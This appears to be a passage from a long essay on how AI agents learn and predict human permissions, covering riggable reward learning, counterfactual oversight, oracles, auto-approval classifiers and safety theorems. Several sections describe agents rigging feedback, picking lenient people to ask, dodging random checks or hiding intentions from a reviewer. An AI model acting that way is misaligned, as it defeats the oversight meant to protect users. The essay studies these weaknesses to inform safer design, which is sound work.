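People sometimes defend choices they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot answers, pick the better one and explain why. Four times per person, Wu secretly showed them the answer they had rejected, labeled as their choice, when asking for the explanation. Participants did not object to 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star. The swapped answer described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

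People had no stake in these answers, and some of their explanations still matched their original choice, so they hadn't always forgotten it. In earlier studies of moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. But Wu also cites experiments in which swaps had lasting effects, including one that changed how people intended to vote. So if the robot reminds the daughter of what she said on Sunday, it should play back her own words, because if it misreports them, she may defend a permission she never gave.

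Armstrong told the reader that one-step hypotheticals force some choices, but that the answers still contain a lot of information. Armstrong also said that later rationalising isn't a concern, because the agent never asks most of the questions and people don't have to defend answers they haven't given. This is a good reply for the answers that the agent only estimates, but it doesn't help with the one question that the robot asks.

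A commenter on the violin example, tailcalled, objected that people's opinions usually get better when they think for longer, so the first answer may be the one to distrust, rather than the later answers that Armstrong treats as tainted. This is often right for medicines, since the daughter may have spoken to a pharmacist by the end of the week. Whether her later answer is better probably depends on who guided her thinking, because a week of talking to a robot that benefits from a yes might not improve her answer the way a week of talking to the pharmacist should.

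*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what can go wrong if an agent is rewarded according to people's final judgement. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want this and would score it at −100, but once the system has turned him into a believer, he scores it at +100. An agent rewarded according to his final view will therefore convert him. An agent that relied on his first view instead would hold him to it even if he later had good reasons to change his mind.

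### Choosing a question for its answer

An agent can get a convenient answer without changing anyone's mind by choosing whom to ask. It can also avoid asking. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Banking is easier to succeed at, and if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can get the easier goal by asking the mother.

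They call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change what it should expect to learn on average. They call it uninfluenceable if facts about the world settle the right goal and asking only uncovers those facts. This means that

*P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ *P*(*R* | μ) × *P*(μ | *h*)

*R* is a possible goal, *h* is everything the agent has done and observed, and the sum is over every possible world μ. The agent's actions can affect only the last factor, how likely it thinks each world is, and not which goal is right in a given world.

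The researchers tested this on a small grid, where reaching the money earned a banker 10 points, reaching the stethoscope earned a doctor 1 point, and each step subtracted 0.1 points. Before asking anyone, an agent treated the two goals as equally likely. The researchers compared an ordinary agent with one whose goal was whatever the mother would say, whether or not it asked her. They assumed her answer would be correct.

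| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent did | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score by the mother's word | Score of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", and the agent knows this | Asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", and the agent knows this | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asked the father, who was nearer, and obeyed him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

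In the first case, the agent wasted steps on a question whose answer it already knew, because banking would become its goal only once it heard the answer. In the second, it avoided a question because it knew the answer would be unwelcome. The third case isn't riggable, since both parents are equally likely to give either answer, but the agent's choice of parent still affected which goal it adopted.

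A household robot rewarded for completing tasks would have similar incentives. If the daughter is more lenient than her brother, and most lenient at eleven at night, the robot would do best by asking her at eleven. If it expected everyone to refuse, it would do best by not asking. Forbidding everything that nobody has allowed removes the incentive not to ask, because the robot gains nothing by staying silent. But it strengthens the incentive to ask whoever is most lenient, when they are most lenient, because the robot then needs permission before it can do anything.

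### Learning from the answer people would have given

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate their remedy with a goal in an envelope. If people tell an agent to pursue whatever goal is in the envelope in an hour, it can write an easy goal and put it in. The agent gains nothing by doing this if people instead tell it to pursue the goal that would have been there if they had never switched it on.

This works for any learning process. Designers choose a fixed default behavior, and the agent's goal becomes whatever it would have learned by following that default. In the grid, the default was to go straight to the mother. For the household robot, silence would be a poor default, because the daughter might then never form a view about tablets. A better default might be to ask her one short, plain question at breakfast, much like a one-step hypothetical. The robot could still ask her at eleven at night,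 but a yes would count only as evidence of what she would have said at breakfast.

The remedy assumes that the agent can work out what people would have said. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), it can if people's answers come from stable processes that it can learn about and that work the same way in the real and imagined worlds. These conditions become harder to check the longer the robot lives with the family, because it has fewer recent examples of answers it hasn't influenced. Designers must also define the default precisely, including what counts as asking and who counts as the daughter.

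Designers could instead treat the family's wishes as a hidden fact and their answers as evidence about it. The robot would then gain little from pressing the daughter for a yes, because it would count a yes given under pressure as weak evidence. But designers would have to specify in advance how her wishes lead to her answers, including when she is tired or under pressure. The robot can't learn this from data, because it never observes her wishes.

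Neither approach removes the agent's desire for information. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to find out what they want. The paper also warns that an agent following the counterfactual approach may ignore a real correction if people wouldn't have made it under the default. Suppose the robot drops a tablet at noon, the mother's dog eats it, and the daughter bans the robot from touching medicines. Under the default, where the robot does nothing but ask its question at breakfast, there would have been no accident and no ban, so the robot might conclude that the ban doesn't count.

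Carroll and colleagues object that relying on the views people would have held without the AI gives up good influence, such as teaching. Relying on those views may not prevent bad influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would never pursue it on his own. An assistant that served this ambition would push him into a life he would come to hate. Carroll and colleagues also consider allowing only behaviour that every version of the person, influenced or not, would consider at least as good as the AI doing nothing. In some cases, this rule permits only doing nothing.

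For prohibitions, designers could have the robot obey every no, however it came about, and use the counterfactual test only to decide whether a yes is genuine. The robot would then respect the ban after the accident, and it would gain little by asking the daughter at eleven. It might sometimes obey a no that she would never have given at breakfast, but she can correct that by giving permission.

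## Can the machine predict the answer instead of asking?

If the household robot can predict what the daughter would have said at breakfast, it may not need to ask her about most evenings. It could act on its predictions and ask her only now and then to check whether they are accurate.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described this arrangement in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on the website Arbital. People usually discuss three ways to supervise a machine. It can act alone, do what a person tells it ("human in the loop"), or act while a person watches and overrides it when necessary ("human on the loop"). Christiano added a fourth, in which the machine does what it predicts a person would tell it to do if asked.

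### How the coin works

Before each decision, the system flips a biased coin. If it comes up heads, which in Christiano's example happens once in 100,000 flips, the system describes the case to a person and asks for a judgement. Whether or not it asks, the system predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction. Comparing the real answers with the predictions reveals the predictor's errors.

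Because the system doesn't wait for the answer, the person can spend hours on a decision that the machine made in a second. The daughter could read the leaflet and call the pharmacist before she replies. The robot then learns to predict the conclusion she would reach after this research, not what she would say with the robot waiting at the bedside. One person can also supervise many machines, and a group can answer in place of one person.

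But if the robot wrongly predicts a yes, the woman will have swallowed the tablet before her daughter answers, so the consultation protects her only on later evenings.

The coin must also be unpredictable. If the robot could tell which decisions the daughter would check, it could predict her well on those and badly on all the others, and her corrections would never reach the bad ones. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano explains that the system should make its decision first, and a random draw should then determine whether a person judges it. If the system can't foresee the draw, then

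*P*(wrong | checked) = *P*(wrong | not checked)

A system that does well on the checked decisions must therefore do equally well, on average, on the rest. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because a system can learn coincidences that hold in its training examples but fail elsewhere. A robot trained in homes where the patient's tablets always came in white boxes might identify them by the colour of the box.

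### What rare checks miss

If the robot consults a person on 0.001% of its decisions, it does so about ten times in a million decisions. If it also seriously mispredicts one decision in 10,000, that million contains about 100 serious mispredictions, and the expected number that a person sees is 100 × 0.00001 = 0.001. Nobody would see any of them in 999 out of 1,000 sets of a million decisions.

Ten consultations without a mistake would be weak evidence that the predictor is reliable. A predictor that was wrong a quarter of the time would still get all ten right about 6% of the time. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 10,000, people would need about 30,000 consultations without an error, which would take three billion decisions.

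More frequent checks help, but not enough when errors are irreversible. If people check a fraction *p* of decisions, the first serious misprediction they see is, on average, the (1/*p*)th that the machine makes. At Christiano's rate, that is the 100,000th. If they checked 1% of decisions, it would be the 100th, and they would be consulted 10,000 times per million decisions.

Christiano expects that a capable predictor would rarely need to consult people, because it can learn from other evidence. Someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict that the speaker would object to dropping them. Such evidence would make mispredictions rarer, but the family would still have to take the predictor's accuracy largely on trust.

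He also worked out how slowly a predictor can learn from random checks. In *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, a system answers 100,000 questions a day, a person checks one, and a day is bad if even one answer is unacceptable. Suppose the predictor lacks 10 bits of information about how people answer, and seeing people's answers to all of a bad day's questions would provide at least 1 bit. Checking one question at random would then provide at least 1/100,000 of a bit on average, so there could be a million bad days, or about 2,700 years, before the predictor learned all 10 bits.

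### Checking the doubtful cases more often

One remedy is to ask more often when the predictor is unsure. Suppose the robot flags 1,000 of its million decisions as doubtful, and these include 90 of the 100 serious mispredictions. If the daughter checks 10% of the flagged decisions and 0.001% of the others, she answers about 110 questions and sees about nine of those mispredictions.

The coin's guarantee no longer holds in its simple form. About 8% of the checked decisions are wrong, compared with 0.01% of all decisions. But the designers know how likely each decision was to be checked, so they can correct for this. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, estimate an average over *n* cases with

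(1/*n*) × Σ [*f* + (*Y* − *f*) × ξ/π]

Here *f* is the prediction for a case, *Y* is the true answer, π is the chance of checking it, and ξ is 1 if someone checked it and 0 otherwise. Dividing by π makes each checked case stand for the similar ones that nobody checked. The estimate is right on average no matter how bad the predictor is.

In the robot's case, each flagged misprediction that the daughter sees counts as 10, so nine of them give an estimate of 90. The other ten mispredictions each have a one in 100,000 chance of being checked, and each would count as 100,000 if checked. On average they add 10, which brings the estimate to the correct total of 100. In practice, the estimate would nearly always be around 90 and very occasionally about 100,000 too high. If the robot were confident about all 100 mispredictions, the estimate would nearly always be zero.

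Zrnic and Candès therefore mix in some checks that ignore the predictor's confidence. When they update the predictor as answers come in, they spread half of the checks evenly by default. A robot that asked only when it was unsure would never discover a confident mistake by asking, and no weighting of the answers could correct for that.

If checks depend on the robot's confidence, the robot can also partly predict when it will be checked. It could then avoid checks by reporting high confidence. Designers can limit this by having a separate program estimate the uncertainty and by keeping some checks purely random.

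Choosing questions by disagreement can teach a predictor much faster than relying on the coin alone. Christiano notes that if a predictor has an explicit list of hypotheses and at least one in 1,000 is good enough, asking about the case on which the hypotheses disagree most limits the bad days to 1,000 instead of a million. A neural network has no such list, and Christiano left the problem open for such predictors.

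Designers can also look for confident mistakes by composing hypothetical cases, as ReQueST does. But the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that this search can take too much computation when catastrophic behaviour is extremely rare.

### What can still go wrong

Christiano claims several advantages besides reducing the work of supervision. The person can take account of considerations that nobody knows how to put in a formula. The predicted answer can change with circumstances, provided the predictor knows about them. Designers can also test whether the prediction is better than live supervision. They would record some decisions, have people think about them at length, and see whether the machine or a hurried person came closer to the answer those people reached. If the machine did, there would be less reason to object to letting it decide.

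Christiano argues that with a good predictor, every failure is either a wrong prediction or a mistake the person would have made too. If the daughter doesn't know that two of her mother's drugs are dangerous together, a machine that predicts her answer perfectly will predict yes, even though the combination could harm her mother.

The person must also remain available and able to judge, as Christiano acknowledges in *Synthesizing training data*. The system also needs frequent answers to respond quickly to changes. If a robot made 1,000 decisions a day and consulted the daughter on 0.001% of them, it would ask her about once every 100 days. If she changed her mind about painkillers in the meantime, the robot would have to learn that some other way.

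A more serious problem is a system with a motive to bypass the person. Christiano accepts that such a system would have many opportunities to do so, and that his proposal doesn't change this. The predictor is one more part that can fail, alongside the communication channel and the person's understanding of the case. He thinks designers will most likely have to ensure that the system has no such motive.

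The coin would be a weak defence against a system planning a single harmful act. The act would have a 99.999% chance of going unchecked, and even if it were checked, the answer could arrive after the damage was done. The guarantee covers average behaviour over many decisions, so it does not rule out one such act.

### Counterfactual oracles

An oracle, in AI safety research, is a system that only answers questions. If designers reward an oracle for accurate forecasts, it may choose a forecast that makes itself come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle" to remove this incentive. Occasionally and at random, a mechanism hides the answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and scores the hidden answer. The oracle's reward is

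*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

*I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity the oracle has to forecast, and *o* is its answer. *S* is a score, such as −(*F* − *o*)², that is highest on average when the answer equals the expected value of *F*. The oracle gets zero reward when people read its answer, so it does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read it.

An experiment tested this with forecasts for 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company was going to make 6 and the published forecast was 6, the company made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. After training, the oracle's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones, because the oracle was still forecasting the profit each company would have made without publicity.

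*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points out that Christiano's proposal is this design applied to predicting a person, with heads corresponding to the erasure. The oracle's output must not influence the answer used to score it, so the daughter must reply without seeing the robot's prediction. Reading "I expect you would agree" might be enough to make her agree. She also shouldn't know how the evening turned out, because hindsight would affect her judgement. The family can hardly hide from her that her mother fell ill, so the robot may have to consult someone outside the home.

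In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so nobody has to hide a real answer. Christiano similarly suggests that a strong enough predictor might not need real consultations. Designers could tell it to predict what Bob would say if they had trained him to supervise it. This would save Bob's time but remove the most direct evidence of whether the predictions are right.

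### Predicting what people will permit

Researchers have begun to measure how well machines predict which permissions people will grant. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked about 200 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. For hypothetical tasks, such as retrieving last year's tax details, participants decided which of their data the assistant could share. They could answer "always" or "never", or say yes or no for now and ask to be consulted next time.

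The predictor was a language model that received a person's profile, their earlier decisions, and recommendations based on people who had decided similarly. It was 85.1% accurate on new tasks. It wrongly approved 15.2% of the requests that people had refused, and wrongly refused 14.8% of those they had allowed. People had allowed 69% of the requests in the test, so a program that approved everything would have been 69% accurate. The predictor was only 66.9% accurate without any earlier decisions, and 77.7% accurate with decisions from one to four tasks.

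Accuracy rose to 94.4% on the predictions the machine was most confident about, but these covered only 25.9% of requests. An assistant that relied on them would still have to ask about the other three-quarters, and about one in 18 of the decisions it made without asking would be wrong.

These figures probably overstate the predictor's accuracy in the cases that matter most. The test excluded every answer that included "ask me next time". These made up more than half of the answers when the task needed the requested data, and many were presumably about cases close to people's limits. Accuracy also varied widely between people. The predictor was right only 49% of the time for one participant, who shared data freely for travel, health and the smart home but mostly refused for finance, shopping and social life.

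Participants also made mistakes, which a perfect predictor would reproduce. When they wrongly believed that a task needed some piece of data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time.

A person's profile is a poor substitute for their past decisions. In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) gave nine language models the profiles of 1,000 people from five earlier studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues. The profiles covered people's experience with AI, their stated attitudes to privacy and, in three of the studies, details such as age. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted 40.4% of their answers about sharing data. Most questions offered four or five possible answers, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 85.1% on a yes-or-no choice. Larger models and more reasoning made almost no difference, which suggests that the profiles lacked the necessary information.

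### Approving an agent's actions automatically

AI companies already use automatic approval in coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's computer. These agents used to ask the user before any risky step, and many users stopped reading the requests. Automatic approval combines general safety rules with a judgement about what the user has authorised, and it models one person's answers less closely than Christiano imagined.

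*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in OpenAI's Codex. The agent works freely inside a restricted area, and a separate agent reviews any action that would reach outside it. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

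Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. Later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

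BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with a less favourable result. The test used 128 scenarios that varied, among other things, how many objects an action could affect and how risky the setting was.

In the table, wrong approvals are a share of the actions the system should have refused, and wrong refusals are a share of the actions it should have allowed.

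| Test | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, hypothetical data requests | 15.2% | 14.8% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, Codex | 9.7% of synthetic cases of an agent exceeding its task | 0.9% of real requests that users had approved |
| Anthropic, first account of auto mode | 17% of 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its task; 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions |
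| Anthropic, comparison with testers | 11% of 1,053 dangerous commands | Not reported |
| BestHub, stress test of auto mode | 81.0% of 142 unauthorised actions | 19.8% of 111 permitted actions |

The companies measured wrong refusals on real work, where harmless actions are common. Dangerous actions are rare, so the figures for wrong approvals come from small or artificial sets of cases. Anthropic's 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The measured rate also depends heavily on which cases the testers choose, as the gap between 17% and 81% shows.

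Christiano's coin would provide a figure for real work, but slowly. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the reviewer approves 10% of those, one action in 10,000 is a wrong approval. The earlier calculation used the same error rate, and people almost never saw a mistake.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user who said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) had not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A household robot could make the same mistake if the daughter told it to sort out her mother's tablets and it took that as permission to throw half of them away.

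The comparison with testers shows only that a classifier can beat inattentive people. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Even so, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

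Trębacz and colleagues caution that their reviewer isn't meant to stop a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the restricted area, which the reviewer doesn't monitor.

The household robot can treat the two predictions differently. If it predicts a no, it can leave the tablet where it is and, when waiting is safe, ask the daughter. If it predicts a yes, it can act at once when the question is about a glass of water, but it should still get a real answer about a tablet.

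## What can be proved about an agent that asks before acting?

Unlike tests, a theorem about an agent also covers cases nobody thought to try, as long as they meet its assumptions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* proves two theorems about an agent for which any mistake might be irreversible. The agent can learn only by asking a mentor to show it the right action.

### Multiplying the chances

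At each step, the agent observes its situation *x* and either takes an action *y* or asks the mentor what to do. Each action has a payoff μ(*x*, *y*) between 0 and 1, which is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all *T* steps is the product

μ(*x*₁, *y*₁) × μ(*x*₂, *y*₂) × … × μ(*x*_T, *y*_T)

and the agent tries to make this product as large as possible.

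Suppose the household robot is 99.9% safe at each step. Over 1,000 steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 99% chance, it would have to be about 99.999% safe at each step.

Learning theory usually adds payoffs and requires only that the average loss per step shrink towards zero. That standard is too weak here. If the robot makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps, and each has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the average loss is 0.001 per step. But the chance of avoiding a catastrophe across all 100 mistakes is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

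Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the mentor's chance of getting through all *T* steps minus the agent's. They want the total regret, not just the average, to approach zero as *T* grows. They also want the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero, so that it gradually learns to act without help.

The agent never sees the payoffs. This is realistic, because a robot that brings the wrong tablet and does no harm can't tell whether the risk was 1% or 50%.

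### Learning from similar situations

The agent needs some way to apply an answer to situations it hasn't asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation:

|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × ‖*x* − *x*′‖

Here *x* is the current situation, *x*′ is an earlier one, and π gives the mentor's action in each. The left side is the difference in safety between doing what the mentor would do now and copying what the mentor did then. The right side is the distance between the two situations times a constant *L*. If *L* is 0.02 and tonight is 0.5 units from last Tuesday, copying what the daughter did on Tuesday lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most one percentage point.

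Whether the assumption holds depends on how the designers describe situations. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm, which normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, recording size on an ordinary scale would break the assumption, and a better description would place the two spots far apart. Similarly, two evenings that differ only in the name on the pill box must count as very different for the robot. The agent must be able to measure how far a new situation is from the relevant earlier ones, but it doesn't need to know the description itself.

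Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's action were certain to cause a catastrophe, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues proved that no agent that asks at a vanishing rate can do this in general, even when the mentor's policy is fairly simple.

### Why asking less and less can fail

Local generalisation alone isn't enough to guarantee that an agent avoids catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues' first theorem shows that for any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero, worst-case expected regret approaches 1, the highest possible value. This means there are worlds in which the mentor would certainly avoid catastrophe but the agent almost certainly won't.

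To prove this, they describe each situation by a random number between 0 and 1, divide that range into equal sections, and give the agent two actions. In each section, one action is safe throughout and the other is slightly risky, with no pattern to which is which. The risky action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalisation. The agent therefore learns nothing about one section from an answer about another.

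Suppose *L* is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess on about 900,000 steps and is wrong on about 450,000 of them. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the chance of surviving all of them is about e^−11.25, or roughly 0.001%.

For the proof to work, there have to be more sections than questions the agent asks, but fewer sections than steps. If each of the million steps had its own section, local generalisation would make the wrong actions so close to harmless that even an agent that was always wrong would survive about 78% of the time.

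The result holds even if the agent knows *L* and every future situation in advance, so the difficulty comes from the mentor's policy, which has no pattern. A family would be like this mentor if its rule about tablets changed arbitrarily from one minute to the next, but most families are presumably more predictable.

### Policies simple enough to learn

The second theorem, a positive result, assumes that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. Learning theorists have two standard measures of how complicated a class is.

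The VC dimension is the largest number of cases for which the class can produce every pattern of answers. Suppose the robot knows that the daughter will bring the tablet early up to some limit, but doesn't know the limit. For any single case, such as 20 minutes early, some limits give a yes and others a no. But no limit allows 40 minutes and forbids 20. Every pair of cases has a pattern that no limit can produce, so the VC dimension is 1.

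The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force even the best learner to make. The opponent chooses each case after seeing the learner's earlier guesses, but some policy in the class must fit all the answers. If the limit is one of 64 whole numbers of minutes, the Littlestone dimension is 6, because the opponent can keep asking about the middle of the remaining range and declaring the guess wrong. If the limit can be any fraction of a minute, the opponent can do this forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. The VC dimension is still 1.

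Plaut and colleagues proved that total regret and the rate of asking both approach zero if the Littlestone dimension is finite. A finite VC dimension is also enough if the situations are "smooth", meaning no group of situations is much more likely than it would be in a uniform random draw. Smoothness stops an opponent from repeatedly choosing situations right at the boundary. Nobody has settled whether a finite VC dimension is enough without it.

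Standard learning theory requires the same conditions when mistakes are harmless. Plaut and colleagues conclude that if an agent can learn a class of policies when there is no risk of catastrophe, it can also learn that class when there is such a risk, provided it can ask for help.

### The algorithm and its proof

The algorithm combines a standard learning method with a check for unfamiliar situations. The learning method, Hedge, gives a weight to each policy in a finite set that approximates the class. It proposes an action by picking a policy at random, favouring those with more weight. At random steps, the agent asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every policy that would have acted differently. These random questions resemble Christiano's coin flips, except that the mentor answers before the agent acts.

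Before following a proposal, the agent looks for a similar earlier situation in which the mentor took the same action. If it finds none within a set distance, it asks. So if Hedge proposes bringing the tablet, the robot asks unless it has a record of a close enough evening when the daughter brought it.

Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the check limits the harm each one can do. If the robot brings the tablet when the daughter wouldn't have, there must have been a similar evening when she did bring it. By local generalisation, the added risk is at most *L* times the distance between the two evenings. The total added risk is at most this maximum times the number of mistakes.

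Suppose a single number describes each situation and *L* is 1. If we ignore constants and slowly growing factors, the limits for a million steps are about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of 0.01%, for a total of 1%. The agent asks on about 10% of steps. For a billion steps, the total added risk falls to about 0.1% and the agent asks on about 3% of steps.

A longer run is safer because the agent knows the run's length in advance. For a longer run, it requires closer matches before acting alone and asks more questions in total, although they make up a smaller share of the steps.

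Plaut and colleagues also had to show that the check doesn't produce too many questions. Each time the mentor answers, nearby situations become familiar for the action the mentor took. If situations stay within a limited range, the agent eventually runs out of unfamiliar ones.

### Earning reward as well

An agent can avoid catastrophe and still be useless, for example by never doing anything. The paper therefore ended with the open problem of whether an agent that asks less and less can also earn a high reward when its actions have permanent effects and nobody resets the world.

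*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* proves that it can, under similar assumptions. Regret is now the difference between the total rewards of the mentor and the agent when each starts in the same situation and faces the consequences of its own actions. This matters in the Heaven or Hell problem because all actions are equally good once an agent is in Hell. If regret depended only on the agent's choices from then on, it would be zero.

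The proof uses three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

1. It starts with a learner that finds out the mentor's action after every step. Plaut and colleagues make the agent ask at random steps instead, and train the learner only on those. If the learner makes at most 6 mistakes with full information, an agent that asks on 10% of steps makes at most 60 on average.
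2. They add the check for unfamiliar situations, which turns an agent that makes few mistakes into one that avoids catastrophe.
3. They prove, without changing the algorithm, that this agent also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

Avoiding catastrophe in one particular world doesn't generally lead to high reward, but the last step works because the agent never sees the payoffs. Its guarantee therefore holds for every set of payoffs that satisfies local generalisation. This lets Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that represent where actions lead, instead of literal catastrophes. The guarantee then implies that the agent is nearly as likely as the mentor to end up in good situations.

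The agent's shortfall has two parts, one from reaching worse situations than the mentor and one from acting worse in the situations it reaches. Their sum is at most *T* + 1 times the regret in the catastrophe problem. If that regret is 1% over a million steps, and each step is worth at most 1 point, the agent earns at most about 10,000 points less than the mentor.

To the researchers' knowledge, this is the first proof that an agent can earn high reward while becoming self-sufficient in an unknown world with irreversible errors, no resets and no limit on the number of situations. But the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor, so if the daughter is too cautious with tablets, the robot may be too.

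### Agents that can outdo their mentor

Earlier agents could sometimes do better than the person they asked, but only under other assumptions. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how its advisor behaves. The advisor must never take an action that ruins long-term prospects, and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action.

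The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans the best course of action under it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor takes only safe actions. Otherwise, the agent lets the advisor decide. For example, the robot would let the daughter decide about a tablet in a visitor's box if any remaining hypothesis implied that she would never bring it.

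Kosoy proved that this agent's reward approaches the best possible, even if the advisor chooses among safe actions at random. The limit on how many decisions the agent hands over grows slowly, increasing only tenfold when the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the list of hypotheses grows. With 100 hypotheses, the worst-case limit on regret is uninformative until the agent plans over at least a trillion steps or so, even with favourable values for everything else in the formula.

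*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of possible worlds, such as every world that a computer could simulate. The agent considers the most probable worlds, adding them in order until their total probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result among those worlds. It asks the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than this plan, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

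Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and that its chance of asking approaches zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any given kind of event, even if nobody told it that the event was bad.

To see why, suppose nobody has ever given the woman two tablets at once. Imagine a world exactly like the real one, except that all reward stops forever once somebody gives her a double dose. Everything the robot has seen fits both worlds equally well, since they differ only after a double dose. If β is close enough to 1, the robot always considers this imagined world. A double dose then has a worst-case value of zero, so the robot either chooses something else or asks.

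The probability that this protection works is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*)

where *w* is the probability the agent gives to the true world at the start, and *c* is how probable the imagined world is relative to the true one. If *w* is 1/1,000 and *c* is 1/100, a 99% guarantee requires the agent to ignore no more than one ten-millionth of its beliefs. Letting the mentor act for a while at the start can raise *w* and make this easier.

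The protection doesn't cover events that have already happened, so if the daughter once gave her mother a double dose, it wouldn't stop the robot from giving another. We also can't tell from the theorem how long the agent will take to match the mentor, and the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of worlds.

An agent can also ask for a prediction. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (2019), Maillard and colleagues let the agent specify a policy and request roll-outs, which show what happens when someone follows that policy. This is closer to a hypothetical query than asking a mentor what to do now, especially if the roll-outs come from a simulator. But roll-outs don't show whether people accept the outcome.

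| Study | What the agent starts with | Possible situations | Who or what helps | What the agent achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | A learnable class containing the mentor's policy, and a measure of distance | Infinitely many | A mentor of any quality | Approaches the mentor's average reward at a known rate |
| Cohen and Hutter | A list of worlds and mentor policies, possibly infinite, that includes the true ones | No fixed limit | A mentor of any quality | Eventually matches or beats the mentor, at an unknown rate |
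| Kosoy | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | Finitely many | An advisor who is always safe and sometimes takes the best action | Approaches the best possible reward at a known rate |
| Maillard and colleagues | No prior beliefs about which world is real | Finitely many | Roll-outs of policies the agent chooses | Regret grows with the square root of *T* in many worlds, using a number of roll-out steps that grows with log *T* |

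Plaut and colleagues point out that in the worst case, when an irreversible action can be bad enough, both the regret and the number of roll-outs in Maillard and colleagues' method grow in proportion to *T*.

### The cost of a detailed world

When the number of possible situations is infinite, the guarantees weaken sharply as it takes more numbers to describe each one. With *n* numbers, the limits on average regret and on the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both shrink roughly as *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 2). The table leaves out all other factors, so it shows only how the limit on asking changes with *n*.

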